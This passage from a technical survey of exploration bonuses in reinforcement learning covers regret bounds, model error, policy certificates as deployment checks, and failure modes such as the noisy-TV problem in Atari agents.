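More data cannot correct this, but a smaller bonus weight can. Halving both bonuses gives totals of 1.01 for A and 1.00 for B, so A has the higher total. A permanent bonus of 0.20 on each action would also leave A ahead, at 1.20 to 1.10.

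### Estimated transitions

UCBVI plans with estimated transition probabilities P̂, so its policy π̂ is optimal for the augmented reward only in the estimated model. Foster and Rakhlin bound the loss in this case by comparing the learner's estimate of π̂'s return with its actual return.

With a large enough bonus, the learner's value estimates are optimistic, as the backward induction in the previous section showed. Its estimate V_1 at the start of the episode is then at least J(π*), so

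J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ V_1 − J(π̂)

The unknown best policy no longer appears on the right-hand side. Foster and Rakhlin note that this part of the derivation requires optimism only at the start of the episode. Algorithms also make their estimates optimistic at every later time step because that is how they get an optimistic value at the first one.

It remains to find out how far V_1 can exceed J(π̂). Let W_h(s) be the true reward that π̂ can expect from state s at step h onward, and let a be the action it takes there. Then

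V_h(s) ≤ r + Σ P̂ V_{h+1} + b

W_h(s) = r + Σ P W_{h+1}

where the sums run over next states, as before. The first line is an inequality because the learner caps its estimates. Subtracting the second line from the first gives

V_h(s) − W_h(s) ≤ b + m_h + Σ P (V_{h+1} − W_{h+1})

where m_h = Σ P̂ V_{h+1} − Σ P V_{h+1}.

The quantity m_h is the model-error term, the amount by which the estimated transitions overstate the value of what comes next. The final sum is the same difference between V and W one step later, averaged over the states that π̂ really reaches. Applying the inequality again at each later step, until both values are zero at the end, gives

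J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ the expected sum of b + m_h over the H steps of an episode played by π̂

If the estimated transitions are correct, m_h is zero and the bound is B(π̂), as before.

Apart from the cap, r + Σ P̂ V_{h+1} + b equals r + Σ P V_{h+1} + (b + m_h), so the learner acts as if it knew the transitions and received a bonus of b + m_h. The argument for known transitions then bounds the loss by the total of b + m_h along π̂'s path minus the total along π*'s path. *Improved Optimistic Algorithms for Logistic Bandits* (2020) has a lemma of this form for single-step problems. It bounds the regret by adding up the bonus and prediction error of each chosen action, adding the prediction error of the best action and subtracting the best action's bonus. If the bonus always covers the prediction error, the best action's part is at most zero, which leaves at most twice the bonus of each chosen action.

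Some papers leave out the model error. For example, Tirinzoni and colleagues state that the learner's estimate exceeds the true value of π̂ by at most the expected bonus. This bound can be too small when the learner also estimates the rewards or transitions. In a one-step problem, the estimated reward may be too high by as much as the bonus before the learner adds the bonus, so the value estimate can be too high by twice the bonus.

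### How large the model error can be

In problems with many steps, the model error is harder to bound than the error the bonus has to cover. The proof of optimism applies Hoeffding's inequality to the fixed function V*, but the model error involves the learner's V_{h+1}, to which the inequality does not directly apply.

Foster and Rakhlin bound the error for every possible value function at once. They scale rewards so that the total reward in an episode is at most 1, and let n be the number of times the learner has taken a given action in a given state at a given step. With T episodes, their bonus is 2√(ln(2SAHT/δ)/n), and their bound on the model error is 8√(S ln(2SAHT/δ)/n), which is larger by a factor of 4√S.

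In a problem with the same sizes and settings as the earlier RiverSwim example, where an episode has 10 steps, the bonus is about 8.9/√n and the bound on the model error is about 79.6/√n. Suppose π̂ always takes the same ten actions in the same ten states, and the learner has done the same in all 100,000 episodes. Together, the two terms add about 0.28 per step to the bound on the loss, for a total of 2.8, although the loss cannot be more than 1. After a run of this length, the bound shows what the loss depends on, but it is useless for measuring how much value a particular policy loses.

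Most of that total comes from covering every value function. A sharper proof splits V_{h+1} into V* and the difference V_{h+1} − V*. The bonus already covers the error on V*, and the error on the difference shrinks as the learner's estimates approach the true values. If the model error were no larger than the bonus, the total in the example would be about 0.56.

Another approach is to make the bonus large enough to cover the error on the learner's own values. *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) does this for tasks with discounting. It proves that each new estimate is then at least as high as the value computed from the true transitions and the learner's current estimates, and higher by at most twice the bonus.

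### Why the bound follows the learner's own path

The expected sum in the bound is over the states that π̂ reaches in the real environment. Running π̂ raises the visit counts of those states, which lowers the bonuses in the bound. The next section covers how these sums add up over a whole training run.

A bound along π*'s path would be much less useful. Suppose the best route runs through a corridor that the learner has never entered. Without a bonus, the learner might wrongly estimate the corridor's value as zero and stay away. Its estimates along its own route could be perfectly accurate without revealing the loss. An optimistic bonus gives the unexplored corridor a high estimated value, so the learner avoids it only if another route has an even higher estimate. If the estimates along that other route are accurate, its true value must be close to the best achievable.

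The formula for V_1 − J(π̂) does not depend on optimism. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) has a lemma that covers any sequence of value estimates and the policy that always takes the action with the highest estimate. Under the lemma, the policy's predicted value can be far from its true value only if the estimates are inconsistent at the states and actions the policy is expected to visit. Optimism turns an accurate prediction for π̂ into a guarantee about π*. With optimism, the errors at each step add, but Foster and Rakhlin warn that without it, small changes in the estimates can make the policy exponentially worse as the number of steps grows.

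### When the bonus is too small for optimism

A bonus tuned to well below the size that the proof requires may not make the estimates optimistic. The loss then has two parts:

J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − V_1] + [V_1 − J(π̂)]

The first bracket is positive if the learner underestimates the best achievable value, and the second is positive if it overestimates the value of its own policy. A smaller bonus tends to reduce the overestimate but makes an underestimate more likely.

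*Closing the Log Gap* (Zamir, Boone and colleagues, 2026) modifies UCBVI to accept some underestimation. It replaces the fixed logarithm in the standard bonus with one that shrinks as the visit count grows. This bonus no longer guarantees optimism, so the usual backward induction fails.

Instead, they proved that if the learner underestimates the value at the next step, the error grows by a factor of at most 1 + 1/(4H) as it carries back to the present step, and so by a factor of less than 2 over the whole episode. The total underestimate is at most about twice the expected sum, along π*'s path, of the amounts by which the bonus falls short of the estimation error. The loss from too little bonus therefore depends on the best policy's path, where the learner may have few data, while the loss from too much depends on the learner's own path.

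Zamir and colleagues balanced the two losses to obtain an expected regret of order √(H³SAK) when the number of episodes K is large enough. This matches the best possible rate, without the extra logarithmic factor in earlier results.

The bonus in this result is too large for practical use. It contains a term for small counts, 4096·H²·S·L/n, where L is another logarithm. In the RiverSwim example, this term is more than 1,100 even for an action tried in all 100,000 episodes, while value estimates are capped at 10 or less, so the learner would treat all its actions as equally good for the whole run. Zamir and colleagues write that the constants could probably be improved significantly.

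### Bonuses that make optimisation easier

All these bounds give the largest loss in value that a bonus can cause, but a bonus can also help training find a better policy. Bolland, Lambrechts and Ernst (2024), in *Behind the Myth of Exploration in Policy Gradients*, study this for policy-gradient methods, which repeatedly adjust a policy's parameters in the direction that seems to raise the training objective. The objective is J + B, where B includes any bonus weights.

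The objective is ε-coherent if the policy that maximises it has a true value within ε of the best achievable. It is therefore ε-coherent when ε equals the error term B(π̂) − B(π*). This holds even if the bonus depends on the policy, because the two-line proof uses only the total bonus each policy collects.

One such bonus is action entropy, −ln π(a|s), which is larger for actions that the policy rarely takes. With A actions, its expected value is at most ln A per step, so with a weight c and discount factor γ, the loss is at most c·ln A/(1−γ). For four actions, a weight of 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound is about 1.39. Whether this is acceptable depends on the scale of the true reward.

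Their other criterion is whether training can find the objective's maximum. They call an objective pseudoconcave if it has a single maximum and no other point where the gradient is zero. Gradient ascent can then reach the maximum, given suitable step sizes and gradient estimates. If the objective is also ε-coherent, the resulting policy is within ε of the best.

The two criteria can conflict. In one of Bolland and colleagues' examples, a car starts in a shallow valley, and a hill separates it from a deeper valley where the reward is higher. The policy has two parameters, one for how strongly the car steers towards the target and one for how much randomness it adds. The true value has a local maximum as well as the global one, so gradient ascent can get stuck. They added a bonus for spreading visits evenly over positions. With a very small weight on the bonus, the best policy for the combined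 objective was close to the best for the true reward. As the weight rose, the local maximum eventually disappeared, but the two policies moved further apart. At a weight of 0.1, both criteria held: the combined objective had a single maximum, and the true value there was within 1 of the best.

No bonus can both preserve the best policy in every environment and remove misleading local maxima from the objective. Bolland and colleagues draw on a 1999 theorem by Andrew Ng and colleagues, under which a bonus that always preserves the best policy cannot reshape the objective, so any misleading local maxima in the true value remain.

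A bonus can help even when the true value has no local maximum. The second example is a corridor of 15 tiles with a reward of 100 at the far end. Each action moves the learner only 30% of the time, and the policy has a single parameter, the probability of choosing to go right. Any increase in this probability improves the true value, so always going right is best. But a learner that usually goes left almost never reaches the reward, so its gradient estimate from eight runs of 100 steps is nearly always zero. With an entropy bonus on positions or actions, a larger share of the updates increased the probability of going right.

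Bolland and colleagues report that both bonuses left the best policy unchanged. For action entropy this can be only approximately true, because the entropy's slope becomes infinite as the policy approaches certainty. The policy that maximizes the objective with this bonus therefore goes right with probability slightly below 1.

They define two further criteria for these updates. A bonus is δ-efficient if, at almost every parameter setting, an update improves the training objective with probability at least δ. Attraction addresses the risk that training maximises only the bonus, which often has a much clearer gradient than a rare reward. A bonus is δ-attractive if the parameters that maximise the bonus alone lie in a region around the best parameters for the full objective, and if almost everywhere in that region an update raises the true value with probability at least δ. A learner that has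 drifted towards the bonus can then still learn to obtain the reward.

In the bound with imperfect optimisation, a bonus of this kind reduces u but adds to the error term. Suppose training without a bonus gets stuck at a policy worth 0.5 when the best is worth 1.0. The error term is zero, but u is 0.5. If a bonus with an error term of 0.1 lets training reach the maximum of the new objective, the loss is at most 0.1, so the designer gets a better policy even though the bonus changes which policy is best for the training objective.

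The evidence for these criteria comes mainly from problems with one or two parameters, where Bolland and colleagues could plot the whole objective. They also studied neural-network policies in small grid worlds, but had to approximate how often a policy visits each state. For a large network, nobody can directly check whether the objective has a single maximum or measure how far its maximiser is from the best policy. Bolland and colleagues suggest that in complex environments the bonus weight may need to change during training. A high weight early on can help the learner get past local maxima, and a lower weight later brings the maximum of the objective closer to the best policy for the true reward.

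## When the loss can be bounded, and how to certify it

The bound on a policy's value loss adds up the bonuses and model errors along the policy's own path. It is useful only if it shrinks as the learner collects data, and researchers have proved that it does for small problems under five conditions. The same conditions let the learner calculate, before each episode, an upper limit on how much value its current policy loses.

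### What the proofs require

The bonus has to be at least as large as the estimation error. Otherwise, the learner can permanently abandon the best action, as in Kolter and Ng's two-option bandit.

The bonus also has to shrink with visits. A permanent bonus can keep the learner on a worse policy forever, unless it comes from a potential function, which leaves the best policy unchanged and is covered in a later section. How fast the bonus shrinks matters too. A bonus of 1/√N on the Nth visit averages about 2/√N over the first N visits, so halving the average takes four times as many visits. A bonus of 1/N^(1/4) also shrinks to zero, but halving its average takes sixteen times as many visits.

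The number of things to learn must be limited. If the learner counts every screen image as a separate state, its bonuses hardly ever shrink, so it needs some structure that lets experience in one state improve its estimates in others. A flexible network does not guarantee this. Foster and Rakhlin show that optimism can fail for general function classes, and that learning can take too many episodes even when the class contains the correct value function.

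Planning has to be nearly exact, because any shortfall adds to the bound. If planning falls short by 0.02 in every episode, the bound on the average loss never drops below 0.02, however much data the learner collects.

Finally, the deployed policy has to face the same dynamics as in training, because visit counts describe only the training environment. If the dynamics change but the rewards don't, a lemma in Foster and Rakhlin bounds the change in a policy's value for tasks where the total reward in an episode is at most 1. The value changes by at most the expected sum, over the steps of the episode, of the largest change in the probability of any set of next states.

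If that shift is 0.01 at each of 20 steps, the best achievable value may rise by 0.2 while the deployed policy's value falls by 0.2, so the loss can grow by 0.4. More training data would not reduce this part of the loss.

### Adding up the bonuses over training

To bound the regret of UCBVI, Foster and Rakhlin add up the per-episode bounds over all T episodes. In each bound, both the bonus and the limit on the model error are a constant times 1/√n, where n is the number of earlier visits to that action in that state at that step. The sum then takes four steps:

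1. The bound for each episode is an average over the states the policy might visit. Replacing these with the states it did visit changes the total by at most an amount of order √(HT), with high probability.
2. For one state, action and step, the terms 1/√1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√N add up to at most 2√N. For 100 visits the sum is 18.6 and the limit is 20.
3. Each episode makes exactly one visit at each step, so the visits to the S·A state-action pairs at that step add up to T. The sum of their square roots is largest when the visits are spread evenly, which gives √(SAT).
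4. With H steps, the total is H√(SAT). The limit on the model error has an extra factor of √S, so the regret is of order HS√(AT), up to a logarithmic factor.

The bonus for a state-action pair can therefore be large only during early visits to that pair. Some of these visits may come late in training, but the number of states and actions limits how often that can happen.

The best possible worst-case rate is √(HSAT). The table compares the rates for a problem with 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, ignoring constants, logarithms and terms that grow only logarithmically with T.

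| Regret | Average loss | Episodes until the average loss is 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| HS√(AT) | 400/√T | 64 million |
| H√(SAT) | 126/√T | 6.4 million |
| √(HSAT) | 28/√T | 320,000 |

The middle rate comes from a sharper inequality in the proof, which means much of the 64 million is due to a loose proof rather than the learner's behaviour. The best rate also requires a more carefully chosen bonus. At the slowest rate, the bound on the average loss stays above 1, the largest possible loss, for the first 160,000 episodes.

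Foster and Rakhlin warn that papers scale these results differently. If each step can give a reward of up to 1, for a total of up to H per episode, the regret is H times as large. If the transition probabilities are the same at every step, the learner can pool its data across steps, and the best rate improves by a factor of √H.

### The average policy and the last one

A regret bound limits only the average loss of the policies played, so the last policy could still be a bad one. For example, an average loss of 0.05 over 64 million episodes is compatible with 3.2 million policies that have the maximum loss of 1 and 60.8 million that have no loss.

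This can happen in practice because exploration comes in bursts. Dann, Li and colleagues (2019) point out in *Policy Certificates* that performance often drops sharply when the learner starts to explore a new part of the state space. If training stops at that moment, the designer is left with a policy that is still exploring. PAC bounds like those proved for MBIE-EB have a similar gap, since they limit the number of bad episodes but not when those episodes occur.

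One remedy is to deploy the policy from a randomly chosen training episode. Before training, the designer picks an episode number uniformly from 1 to T, then saves the policy used in that episode. Its expected loss is exactly the regret divided by T. By Markov's inequality, the chance that its loss is at least k times this average is at most 1/k. For example, if the average is 0.05, the chance of a loss of 0.5 or more is at most 10%.

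That guarantee is weak for a single draw, but saving ten policies makes it much stronger. Each policy has at most an even chance of losing 0.1 or more, so the chance that all ten do is below one in a thousand. The designer can then run each policy without the bonus for about 1,200 episodes to measure all ten true values to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. Provided the regret bound holds, the policy with the best measured value loses less than 0.2, with about the same confidence. The tests take 12,000 episodes in total, very few compared with 64 million.

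### Runs that go very wrong

A regret bound usually holds with a probability that the designer chooses in advance, such as 95%. It doesn't limit how bad the other 5% of runs can be. Khodadadian and Moharrami (2025), in *Tail Distribution of Regret in Optimistic Reinforcement Learning*, bound the probability of every level of regret above a baseline. They study a version of UCBVI with the bonus

b = (H − h) √( (0.35·S + μK^α) / n )

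where h is the current step, K is the number of episodes, and the designer chooses μ above 0 and α between 0 and 1. A standard bonus has a logarithm of K where this one has a power, so this one is larger in long runs.

The larger bonus protects against runs in which unlucky early data make the learner stop choosing the best action. The probability that the bonus fails to cover the error somewhere is at most S·A·H·K·exp(−2μK^α). Otherwise, the regret is unlikely to rise far above a baseline of order H³SA(S + K^α)/g, where g is the smallest difference in value between a best action and a worse one in any state. As regret rises above this baseline, the bound on its probability first falls like the tail of a normal distribution, then levels off at roughly exp(−K^α) for very large regret.

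Raising α therefore makes disastrous runs rarer but increases the bound on the expected regret. In the problem with 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, with a million episodes and μ = 1, setting α = 0.2 limits the probability of failure to at most about 1 in 70,000. With α = 0.5 it is effectively zero, but the baseline is 39 times as high. A small power of K is enough protection here, and a larger one sacrifices a lot of reward for a negligible further reduction in risk.

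The designer may not know K in advance, so Khodadadian and Moharrami also analyse a bonus that uses the current episode number in place of K. Early bonuses are then smaller, so early failures are more likely, and the bound for very large regret x falls more gradually, like exp(−(x/H)^α).

All these results require g to be positive, and a small g makes the baseline very high. They are also only upper bounds, so they don't prove that a standard bonus produces more disastrous runs in problems with many steps. There is such evidence for bandits, where algorithms designed for the lowest expected regret can have a surprisingly high probability of extreme regret (Fan and Glynn, cited by Khodadadian and Moharrami).

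### When there are too many states to count

If there are too many states to count, the learner can describe each state and action by a list of d numbers, called features, and measure how much experience it has with each combination of features. *PC-PG* (policy cover–policy gradient; Agarwal, Henaff and colleagues, 2020) uses this idea to give policy-gradient learners a guarantee. The policy cover is the collection of all the policies trained so far, which together reach more of the environment than any one of them.

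Let φ(s,a) be the feature vector. For each policy in the cover, the algorithm averages the matrix φφᵀ over the states and actions that the policy visits. It adds up these averages, plus a small multiple λ of the identity matrix, to obtain a matrix Σ. The bonus is

b(s,a) = 1/(1−γ) if φᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ ≥ β, and 0 otherwise

where β is a threshold and 1/(1−γ) is the largest total discounted reward possible. If every state-action pair has its own feature, φᵀΣ⁻¹φ is roughly proportional to one over the visit count, and the rule resembles R-MAX.

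Suppose there are two features, λ is 1, and 99 policies have visited only actions with features (1, 0). Then Σ is diagonal with entries 100 and 1. The value of φᵀΣ⁻¹φ is 0.01 for an action with features (1, 0), 1 for (0, 1), and about 0.64 for (0.6, 0.8). With β = 0.1, the first action earns no bonus and the other two do. An action with features (1, 0) earns no bonus even in a state the learner has never visited, because the algorithm treats actions with the same features as alike.

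A state is "known" if none of its actions earns a bonus. In known states, the algorithm improves the policy by gradient steps on r + b. In other states, the policy picks at random among the actions that earn a bonus, since all of them are worth trying. Each training run first follows a policy from the cover into the environment, then switches to the policy being trained. Without this step, a policy-gradient learner that always started from the same state might never get data from distant states.

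The bonus jumps from zero to its maximum at the threshold, and a linear function of the features fits such a jump badly. The algorithm therefore fits a linear function to the value minus the immediate bonus, then adds the exact bonus back.

The theorem covers linear Markov decision processes, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of the features. With high probability, PC-PG returns a policy whose true value is within ε of the best. The number of samples it needs is polynomial in 1/ε, 1/(1−γ) and a measure of how many directions the features can take, and does not depend on the number of states. A policy that collects a lot of bonus must visit poorly covered directions, which increases Σ in those directions. With d features, this can happen only a limited number of times. Unlike a regret bound, the theorem applies to the particular policy the algorithm returns.

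If the features are wrong, part of the loss remains however much data the learner collects. Agarwal and colleagues study a learner, PC-PG, that groups similar states and actions and treats each group as one. Its remaining loss is at most 2/(1−γ)³ times the average grouping error over the states that the best policy visits. Earlier algorithms had a bound of about 1/(1−γ)² times the largest error anywhere. PC-PG's extra factor of 1/(1−γ) comes from the bonus, which increases the rewards it has to predict. For γ = 0.9 the multipliers are 2,000 and about 100, so the new bound is tighter only if the average error is less than about a twentieth of the largest.

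In the general case, the remaining loss is at most √(2Aε′)/(1−γ). Here ε′ is the squared error of the best linear value estimate, fitted on the states in the cover and measured on the states the best policy visits. The designer usually can't calculate ε′ because the best policy is unknown.

Averaging over the best policy's path has the clearest advantage when the features are good in only one part of the environment. In one example, going left at the start gives a reward of 1/2, while going right leads into a large tree of states with arbitrary features. PC-PG provably gets a reward close to 1/2, because the tree's features have nothing in common with those on the left and so can't distort the estimates for the left side. It may still miss a higher reward inside the tree.

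Agarwal and colleagues also tested the method on a pair of long chains. The first action selects a chain, and at every later step nine of the ten actions make any later reward impossible. Each correct step has a small penalty, and one chain ends in a reward of 5 and the other in a reward of 2. The table gives the share of 20 runs that solved the task. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a widely used policy-gradient method.

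| Steps in a chain | PPO | PPO with RND | PC-PG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| 5 | 0% | 40% | 100% |
| 10 | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| 15 | 0% | 55% | 100% |

With the RND bonus, the learner reached the end of one chain, but its policy then became nearly deterministic and it stopped exploring the other. It found the larger reward about half the time, as expected if it picked a chain at random. PC-PG avoids this because it keeps its old policies. The theorem doesn't cover these runs, which used neural networks and a continuous version of the bonus.

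### Dilated bonuses

PC-PG assumes that rewards stay the same throughout training. *Policy Optimization in Adversarial MDPs* (Luo, Wei and Lee, 2021) lets an adversary choose new rewards for every episode, and the learner sees only the rewards it collects. The paper studies policy optimisation, which treats each state as a separate bandit problem and gradually shifts probability towards actions with higher estimated values.

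The difficulty lies in whose path the errors follow. Without a bonus, the standard analysis gives

regret ≤ small terms + the sum over episodes of B(π*)

where B(π*) is the total estimation error b along the path of the best policy π*, and "small terms" grow more slowly than the number of episodes. If the learner rarely visits those states, B(π*) can be enormous. Now suppose the learner adds b to the reward and the right side stays the same. The left side gains B(π*) − B(π) in each episode, where π is the learner's policy, and rearranging gives

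regret ≤ small terms + the sum over episodes of B(π)

The unknown path has dropped out, as it did in the two-line proof for known transitions, but the right side changes. The learner now has to estimate future bonuses as well as future rewards, which adds errors. Covering those errors requires a larger bonus, which adds more errors in turn.

Luo and colleagues solve this by giving slightly more weight to later bonuses. Their dilated bonus satisfies

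D(s,a) = b(s,a) + (1 + 1/H) · expected D at the next state and action

An ordinary value recursion would have a factor of 1 in place of 1 + 1/H. The extra 1/H at each step covers the error that the bonus introduces one step later. Over an episode, the factors multiply to at most (1 + 1/H)^H, which is less than 3. The regret is therefore at most the small terms plus three times the bonus that the learner's policies collect.

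For problems with finitely many states, this yields regret of order √T, improving on the previous best of T^(2/3) for policy optimisation in this setting. Halving the average loss takes four times as many episodes at the new rate and eight times as many at the old one. For linear Markov decision processes with unknown transitions, the rate is T^(14/15), and halving the average loss takes 32,768 times as many episodes. The average loss still goes to zero, but far too slowly for a designer to rely on it.

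These guarantees again apply to average performance over training. Because the rewards can change in every episode, the learner's last policy may be bad for the next episode even if the learner has low regret. Foster and Rakhlin write that little is known about exploration with policy gradients beyond tabular and linear problems.

### Policy certificates

A policy certificate bounds the loss of the policy about to run. Optimism implies that this loss is at most V_1 − J(π̂), the optimistic value at the start minus the policy's true value. Since J(π̂) is unknown, Dann and colleagues replace it with a lower bound, computed alongside V_1 from the same data.

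Their algorithm, ORLC (optimistic reinforcement learning with certificates), works backwards from the last step, as UCBVI does. With r̂ and P̂ as the estimated rewards and transitions, it calculates two numbers for each state and action:

U_h(s,a) = r̂ + Σ P̂ · U_{h+1} + ψ

L_h(s,a) = r̂ + Σ P̂ · L_{h+1} − ψ

The upper value U is capped at the largest possible reward, and the lower value L is kept at or above zero. The width ψ serves as the bonus. In each state, the learner takes the action with the highest upper value and uses that same action's lower value to compute L for earlier steps. With high probability, the best achievable value is at most U at the start, and the current policy's true value is at least L at the start. The certificate is U − L at the start.

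In a two-step example, the total reward is at most 1, and the learner's chosen first action has an estimated reward of 0.3. That action leads to state x with estimated probability 0.8 and to state y with probability 0.2. The estimated reward at the second step is 0.5 in x and 0.2 in y. The widths are 0.06 for the first action, 0.05 in x and 0.10 in y.

| | Upper value | Lower value |
|---|---|---|
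| State x | 0.50 + 0.05 = 0.55 | 0.50 − 0.05 = 0.45 |
| State y | 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30 | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 |
| Start | 0.30 + 0.8·0.55 + 0.2·0.30 + 0.06 = 0.86 | 0.30 + 0.8·0.45 + 0.2·0.10 − 0.06 = 0.62 |

The policy's true value is therefore between 0.62 and 0.86, and its loss is at most 0.24, though it may be much smaller or zero. If four times as much data halves every width and the estimates don't change, the range narrows to 0.68–0.80 and the certified bound on the loss falls to 0.12.

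The lower bound is harder to prove than the upper one, because the policy depends on the same data as the estimated transitions. To keep a factor of √S out of the main term of the width, Dann and colleagues bound the error for the fixed function V* and account separately for the difference between V* and the policy's value. That difference is at most U − L, which the algorithm has already calculated for the next step.

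The same gap, U − L, also improves exploration. ORLC can use it in place of the slowly shrinking correction in UCBVI's variance bonus, because the gap directly measures how far the optimistic values might be from the true ones.

The certificates hold for all episodes at once with probability at least 1 − δ. If the task stays the same, the designer can therefore keep the policy with the smallest certificate so far, rather than the last policy or a random one. Dann and colleagues also prove that the certificates shrink. When the reward per step is at most 1, the number of episodes with a certificate above ε is of order SAH²/ε² + S²AH³/ε, up to logarithmic factors.

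In the problem with 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, the largest possible total is 20, so a loss of 5% corresponds to ε = 1. The two terms are then 16,000 and 3.2 million. The first is the best possible rate, but the second determines how long the designer has to wait. The published constants add to the wait because the width ψ contains a term that, for δ = 0.05, exceeds 20 until the learner has tried an action about 78,000 times. Until then, the certificate gives no information about that action. An appendix to the paper has a version with tighter widths.

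Dann and colleagues tested a second algorithm, for tasks that vary with observed background information, such as a patient's medical history. The simulated problem had 10 states, 40 actions and 5 steps, and its rewards depended linearly on ten background numbers. After two million episodes, they changed the distribution of these numbers. The policy's true loss and the certificates both rose sharply, and their correlation over the run was 0.94.

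A certificate of this kind can therefore warn of unfamiliar cases during deployment, as long as the learner observes what has changed and its linear model still holds. It would not respond to an unobserved change in the transition probabilities, because its counts would still describe the old environment. The high correlation shows only that the certificates rose and fell with the true loss, not that they were close to it. Certificates bound the expected total reward, so a certified policy can still do badly in an individual episode.

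### Certificates as a deployment gate

Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, proposes deploying a policy only when its certificate falls below the loss the designer is willing to accept, and otherwise collecting more data. With a tolerance of 0.15, the policy in the worked case would fail with a certificate of 0.24 and pass with one of 0.12.

If the conditions for the certificate hold, the probability of approving a policy that loses more than the tolerance is then at most δ. The test does not similarly limit the probability of rejecting a good policy. Even a policy with no loss fails if the learner has too little data to show that its loss is within the tolerance.

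For some decisions, the lower bound on a policy's value is more useful than the certificate. If the current system has a value of 0.55, a new policy with a lower bound of 0.62 is an improvement, even though its value might be 0.24 below the best policy's. Dann and colleagues suggest this use in medicine, where a doctor would step in unless the policy achieves a minimum treatment outcome.

When the learner has only a fixed set of past data, Steier adds an earlier check on coverage. The designer estimates how many times more often the new policy would visit certain states than they appear in the data. Steier suggests rough cut-offs for this ratio: go ahead below 30, take extra care between 30 and 100, and don't deploy above 100. Policies that pass this check must then pass the certificate test.

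### Why neural networks have no standard certificate

A certificate needs a lower bound on the policy's value and an upper bound on the best achievable value. The designer can easily get the lower bound, even for a neural network, by freezing the policy, switching off the bonus and running test episodes. If each episode's total reward is between 0 and 1, then after 1,000 independent episodes the designer can be 95% confident that the policy's true value is at least the observed average minus 0.04.

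The upper bound is the difficult part, because it has to cover policies that nobody has tried. Visit counts make such a bound possible in a small problem, but RND and curiosity bonuses come with no proof that they cover a network's errors.

Existing proofs for large problems avoid this difficulty by assuming that the learner's class of functions suits the task. Many require completeness, which means that one step of the planning recursion turns any function in the class into another function in the class. Steier writes that this can rarely be checked in practice, and that when such assumptions fail, the algorithm may produce a bad policy without warning. More data doesn't help, because the learner can become confident in the wrong function.

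Steier suggests that a designer check for trouble by fitting linear value functions to data from a random policy and measuring, on separate data, how badly the functions violate the planning recursion. Errors that grow with the number of steps mean the features are inadequate. Small errors are less informative, since the test covers only states that a random policy reaches.

PAC-Bayes bounds need fewer assumptions. They apply to a probability distribution over policies, not to a single one. The designer chooses a distribution P before seeing the data and a distribution Q afterwards. The average true value under Q can then fall short of its estimate by at most about

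√( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

plus corrections for the way the estimate is made, where n is the number of independent episodes and KL measures how far Q has moved from P. For 10,000 episodes and δ = 0.05, this is about 0.07 if KL is 100 and 0.50 if KL is 5,000. The bound is therefore informative only if training stays fairly close to the initial distribution. It also limits only the value of the policies in Q, not their distance from the best possible policy, so it cannot replace a certificate of the loss.

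The designer can still bound the loss if the task has a known maximum reward. Suppose the true reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If a frozen policy succeeds in 970 of 1,000 independent tests, then with 95% confidence its true success rate is at least about 93%, so no policy can beat it by more than about 7 percentage points. This bound holds for any network and any bonus, but it is useful only when the policy is close to the maximum. If the policy succeeds in 60% of tests, the designer can't tell whether the task is hard or the bonus has led training to a poor policy.

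## How the distortion shows in trained agents

When a policy scores badly, its behaviour often shows whether the exploration bonus is the cause. The agent may stay near a source of random noise, keep returning to a hazard, or continue exploring after it has learned the task. Each of these behaviours suggests that the bonus does not meet one of the conditions in the proofs.

### The noisy television

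Suppose an agent in a maze earns a bonus whenever it fails to predict the next image, and one wall of the maze has a television showing static. The agent can never learn to predict the static, so it can keep collecting the bonus throughout training by watching the screen. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. It violates the condition that the bonus must shrink as the agent revisits the same states.

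In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trace prediction errors to four sources: too little data, randomness in the outcome, a network that lacks the information or capacity to predict it, and training that fails to find the best predictor. Only the lack of data is a reason to explore, but a bonus based on the total error rewards the agent for all four.

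In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player collects keys and treasure in a maze of rooms full of traps. An agent with a bonus for failing to predict the next screen's features ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action instead of the one it had just chosen, a setting called sticky actions. At the boundary between the rooms, the agent couldn't know which one it would be in next, so its predictions kept failing and it kept receiving the bonus.

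If the chosen action fails a quarter of the time, even the best prediction has an average squared error of 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.19, times the squared distance between the features of the two possible screens. In the middle of a room, those screens are nearly identical, so the error is tiny. At the boundary, the whole screen changes, so the error and the bonus stay high however often the agent crosses.

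This agent averaged 400 points, while PPO without a bonus averaged 2,497. In another game, Venture, however, the same kind of bonus raised the average from 0 to 1,712.

The problem is worse when the agent controls the noise. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, by Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), warns that such an agent can reward itself without making any progress. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) tested this in a grid of rooms where one action switched on the static. When that action was available, an agent rewarded for prediction errors visited far fewer states. An agent whose bonus accounted for an estimate of the unpredictable part of the error was almost unaffected.

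RND avoids the simplest version of the problem because it predicts a fixed function of the screen, so a coin flip between two familiar screens soon stops producing a bonus. Static is harder to handle because every image is new. In *Beyond Surprise* (2023), the agent carries a television through a 3D maze and can watch a fresh random image whenever it likes. Both RND and the paper's proposed method gave their highest bonuses for the noise, although the noise distracted the agent less under the proposed method. The noise violates the condition that there is a limit on how much there is to learn.

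Transition noise also affects RND. *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that a count-based bonus did about as well as RND on the standard version of Montezuma's Revenge, but better when sticky actions were more frequent.

### Dancing with skulls

Burda and colleagues noticed that once their RND agent had collected all the rewards it could reliably get, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects. In Montezuma's Revenge it jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. They called this "dancing with skulls" and saw similar behaviour in Pitfall!, another Atari game.

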